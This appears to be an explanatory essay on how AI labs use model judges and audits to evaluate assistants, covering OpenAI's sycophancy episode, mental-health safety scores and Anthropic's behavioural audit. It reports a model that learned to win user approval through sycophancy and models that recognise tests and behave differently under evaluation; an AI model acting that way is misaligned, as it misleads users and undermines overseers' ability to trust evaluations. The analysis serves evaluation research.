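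The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI's A/B tests measure success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same ratings as a training signal. A model that learns to win approval will do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI also believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

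The episode shows a gap in what the evaluations covered. It doesn't show that a judge made mistakes, because OpenAI doesn't say which offline evaluations used a model as judge, what instructions the judge had or how the update scored. To test whether the judge was also at fault, people could mark the sycophantic replies in a sample from the April version, and the judge could then grade the same replies for sycophancy. If the judge identified them, the evaluations had only lacked a question about sycophancy, but if it missed them, adding that question would not have helped.

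OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

### Automated grades and clinicians' ratings

In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an update to GPT-5 on three kinds of sensitive conversation. Model judges graded replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately rated about 1,800 replies. The figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), except for the third column, which is derived from the second.

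| Kind of conversation | Compliant replies, August → October version of GPT-5 (automated) | Drop in non-compliant replies | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The automated grades show larger improvements than the clinicians' ratings, but the two methods compare the new model with different older models. The clinicians' ratings therefore can't be used to check whether the judge was too generous. For that, OpenAI would have to report how often the judge and a clinician agreed on the same reply.

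OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Under the simple assumptions used earlier for MT-Bench, a perfect judge would agree with a randomly chosen clinician 82% to 87% of the time. Kappa depends on what share of replies were good, which OpenAI doesn't disclose. Agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.50 if half the replies were good, but only 0.22 if 80% were.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the test sets around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. The selection can also exaggerate the difference between versions, because it can favor a new model that only has different weaknesses. If two equally good models each fail 10% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated, then on a set consisting only of the first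 model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI's sets aren't that extreme, since the August version passed at least 27% of each.

The two documents give different figures for self-harm. In the addendum, the August version scores 87.4% in conversations about intent and 80.5% for requests for instructions, both above the 77% in the table. The 77% must therefore come from a different test set or scoring method. OpenAI also reports "over 95% reliability" in a set of long conversations, but doesn't define reliability or explain how it combined the turns.

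OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies fell by 65% to 80% in actual use. Such estimates are difficult because the relevant conversations are rare. About 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag about 1,100 messages per million, only 99 of them correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the relevant conversations.

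### Grading every reply in a live conversation

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a document about a model's testing and risks), reports mental-health tests with a simulated user. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in August 2026. The simulated user is adversarial and responds to what the model writes, so every conversation can develop differently. OpenAI's standard safety tests grade only the final reply, but these grade every reply, and the score is the share of replies that comply with its policies. By this definition, one bad reply doesn't fail the whole conversation, although OpenAI also writes that it checks whether "any" reply breaks the rules.

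| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm, final reply only | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Self-harm, live conversation | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Mental health, live conversation | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance, live conversation | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

On self-harm, the final-reply test shows almost no difference between the June version and Sol, but in the live test the share of non-compliant replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The two tests use different conversations, so grading every reply may not be the only reason the results differ. The results still show that a model can match its predecessor on one self-harm test and do clearly worse on another.

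The share of compliant replies doesn't show how many conversations were free of violations. If every conversation had ten replies and violations were independent, about 71% of the June version's conversations would be free of violations, compared with 35% of Sol's. If the violations were concentrated in a few conversations, the figures could be as high as 97% and 90%. OpenAI doesn't report how long the conversations were or how the violations were distributed among them.

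It also gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It calls Sol's decline on self-harm statistically significant and the other results, including a fall from 0.989 to 0.961 on emotional reliance, largely comparable. With an ordinary 5% test, that fall would be significant if each model had written about 240 or more independent replies. Either there were fewer replies, or OpenAI used a stricter method, such as one that allows for correlation between replies in the same conversation.

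OpenAI released Sol anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies in experiments with real users, and it said it would investigate the disparity. As in April 2025, the results from users were favorable but another source gave a warning. This time, OpenAI disclosed the warning at launch. Sol's score of 0.901 was also better than the 0.852 of the GPT-5.5 version from May.

The same card's tests of resistance to manipulation use a much stricter rule. A simulated attacker adapts its strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI expects results to vary more with more attempts, partly because the judge also has to be right every time. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless attempts, a model that never gave harmful help would pass a 100-attempt test only 37% of the time.

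### Anthropic's automated behavioral audit

Anthropic describes its automated behavioral audit as its most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. One model, the investigator, converses with the model under test, and a separate judge scores the transcripts. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the version used for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 conversations, two for each of about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The scores cover roughly 30 aspects of behavior, including safety, honesty and character.

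The investigator writes the user's messages and the results of any software tools. It can also write replies for the model under test, or return to an earlier point and try another approach. This helps it find rare problems, but the transcripts are not a random sample of conversations, so a bad score in 5% of them would not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card includes external comparisons made with Petri, the company's tool for audits of this kind. Petri is open source, so outside researchers can read the judge's instructions and run their own audits.

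One of the audit's published scores measures how often a model treats a scenario as a test and lets that influence a choice. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

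That omission makes the audit's other scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the scenarios it treats as tests and 5% of the others. If it treats 32% of scenarios as tests, it misbehaves in 3.7% of all scenarios. If it treats 43% as tests, the figure falls to 3.3%, even though the misbehavior rate for each kind of scenario is unchanged.

A model can also do well overall but get worse in particular areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model so far. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes separate multi-turn safety tests in which it did worse than Opus 5 in conversations about surveillance and influence operations, better in those about biological weapons, and about the same in those about mental health. A worse audit score doesn't necessarily prevent a release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos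 5.1 after finding a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior.

### What the documents disclose

The table compares three OpenAI accounts with Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. The announcement reports an overall audit score and refers readers to a longer system card for the full safety evaluation.

| Detail | GPT-4o account, May 2025 | Sensitive conversations, October 2025 | Live mental-health tests, August 2026 | Opus 4.7 announcement |
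| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge version | Not given | Language models, not named | Not given | Not given |
| Sampling settings | Not given | Not given | Lowest reasoning setting for the tested model; none for the judge | Not given |
| Repeats | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Aggregation rule | Not given | Share of compliant replies | Share of compliant replies | One overall score, formula not given |
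| Human validation | Testers' impressions and users' reactions, not a check on a judge | Clinicians' ratings, but no agreement rate with the judge | Experiments with users, but no check on the judge | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Not given | Significance, but no margins of error | Not given |

None of the four accounts would let a reader estimate how often a second grading would change a verdict.

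OpenAI discloses more about another evaluation, HealthBench, in its August card. It reports the original score, the length-adjusted score, the average reply length and the size of the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, Sol's replies averaged 2,894 characters, and the adjustment is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, so readers can check that the score should fall by about 2.6 points, from 56.6 to 54.0. OpenAI could give similar details about the judge in a few lines.

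### When the judge changes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers not to compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change over time. The reason follows from the earlier model of a score as the deserved value q plus the judge's bias b. If a developer grades an old assistant with an old judge and a new assistant with a new judge, then

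change in average score = (q_new − q_old) + (b_new − b_old)

The first bracket is the real improvement and the second is the change in the judge's strictness. The two published averages can't separate them.

OpenAI's warning doesn't show how large the second bracket can be, because several things change between cards. In Sunkavalli's essay study, the second bracket was 133 points out of 1,000 when the grader changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. A developer who made the same change between releases could see scores fall by that much even if the new assistant wrote the same text as the old one.

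To keep scores comparable when the judge changes, evaluators can grade the old assistant's saved replies with the new judge. If the new judge's bias is the same for both assistants, it cancels out in the comparison. If the test conversations have also changed, the old assistant has to answer the new ones. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it ran the August version of GPT-5 on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. After changing some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it also published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the updated versions.

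Anthropic's audit has changed too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added real computer tools in an isolated environment, according to *Section 4a*, another third-party summary. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit had grown to about 2,000 scenarios by September 2026. A claim that a model has the best score so far is therefore sound only if the older models were tested with the same version of the audit and the same judge.

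Scores can also change because someone finds a mistake. On September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the card's HealthBench results because the evaluation had been set up incorrectly. The card's change log records the correction. Without such a log, two readers could quote different scores for the same model and not know why.

### What real use reveals and what experiments can explain

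A release can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. An experiment with planted faults measures only whether a judge detects the faults that researchers chose to plant. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 didn't include sycophancy, and early use of the updated model made the problem clear within about two days. Release records also show how much scores affect release decisions. Sol and Mythos 5.1 were both released despite a worse result on a test of this kind, and no experiment with stored transcripts could have predicted those decisions.

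However, these records rarely explain why two results differ. Sol's self-harm results may differ because the simulated users were adversarial, unlike most real users, or because OpenAI ran the offline tests without the additional safeguards that protect users in ChatGPT. The judge may also have wrongly flagged some replies, or the experiment with real users may have been too small to detect a problem. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or about 50 in 100,000. If the share of bad replies to those messages tripled from 1% to 3%, the expected number of bad replies per 100,000 messages would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5.

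Experiments that change one condition at a time could separate these explanations. OpenAI could repeat the simulated conversations with the safeguards turned on, then with less adversarial users. Clinicians could grade a sample of the replies that the judge passed and failed, without seeing its verdicts.
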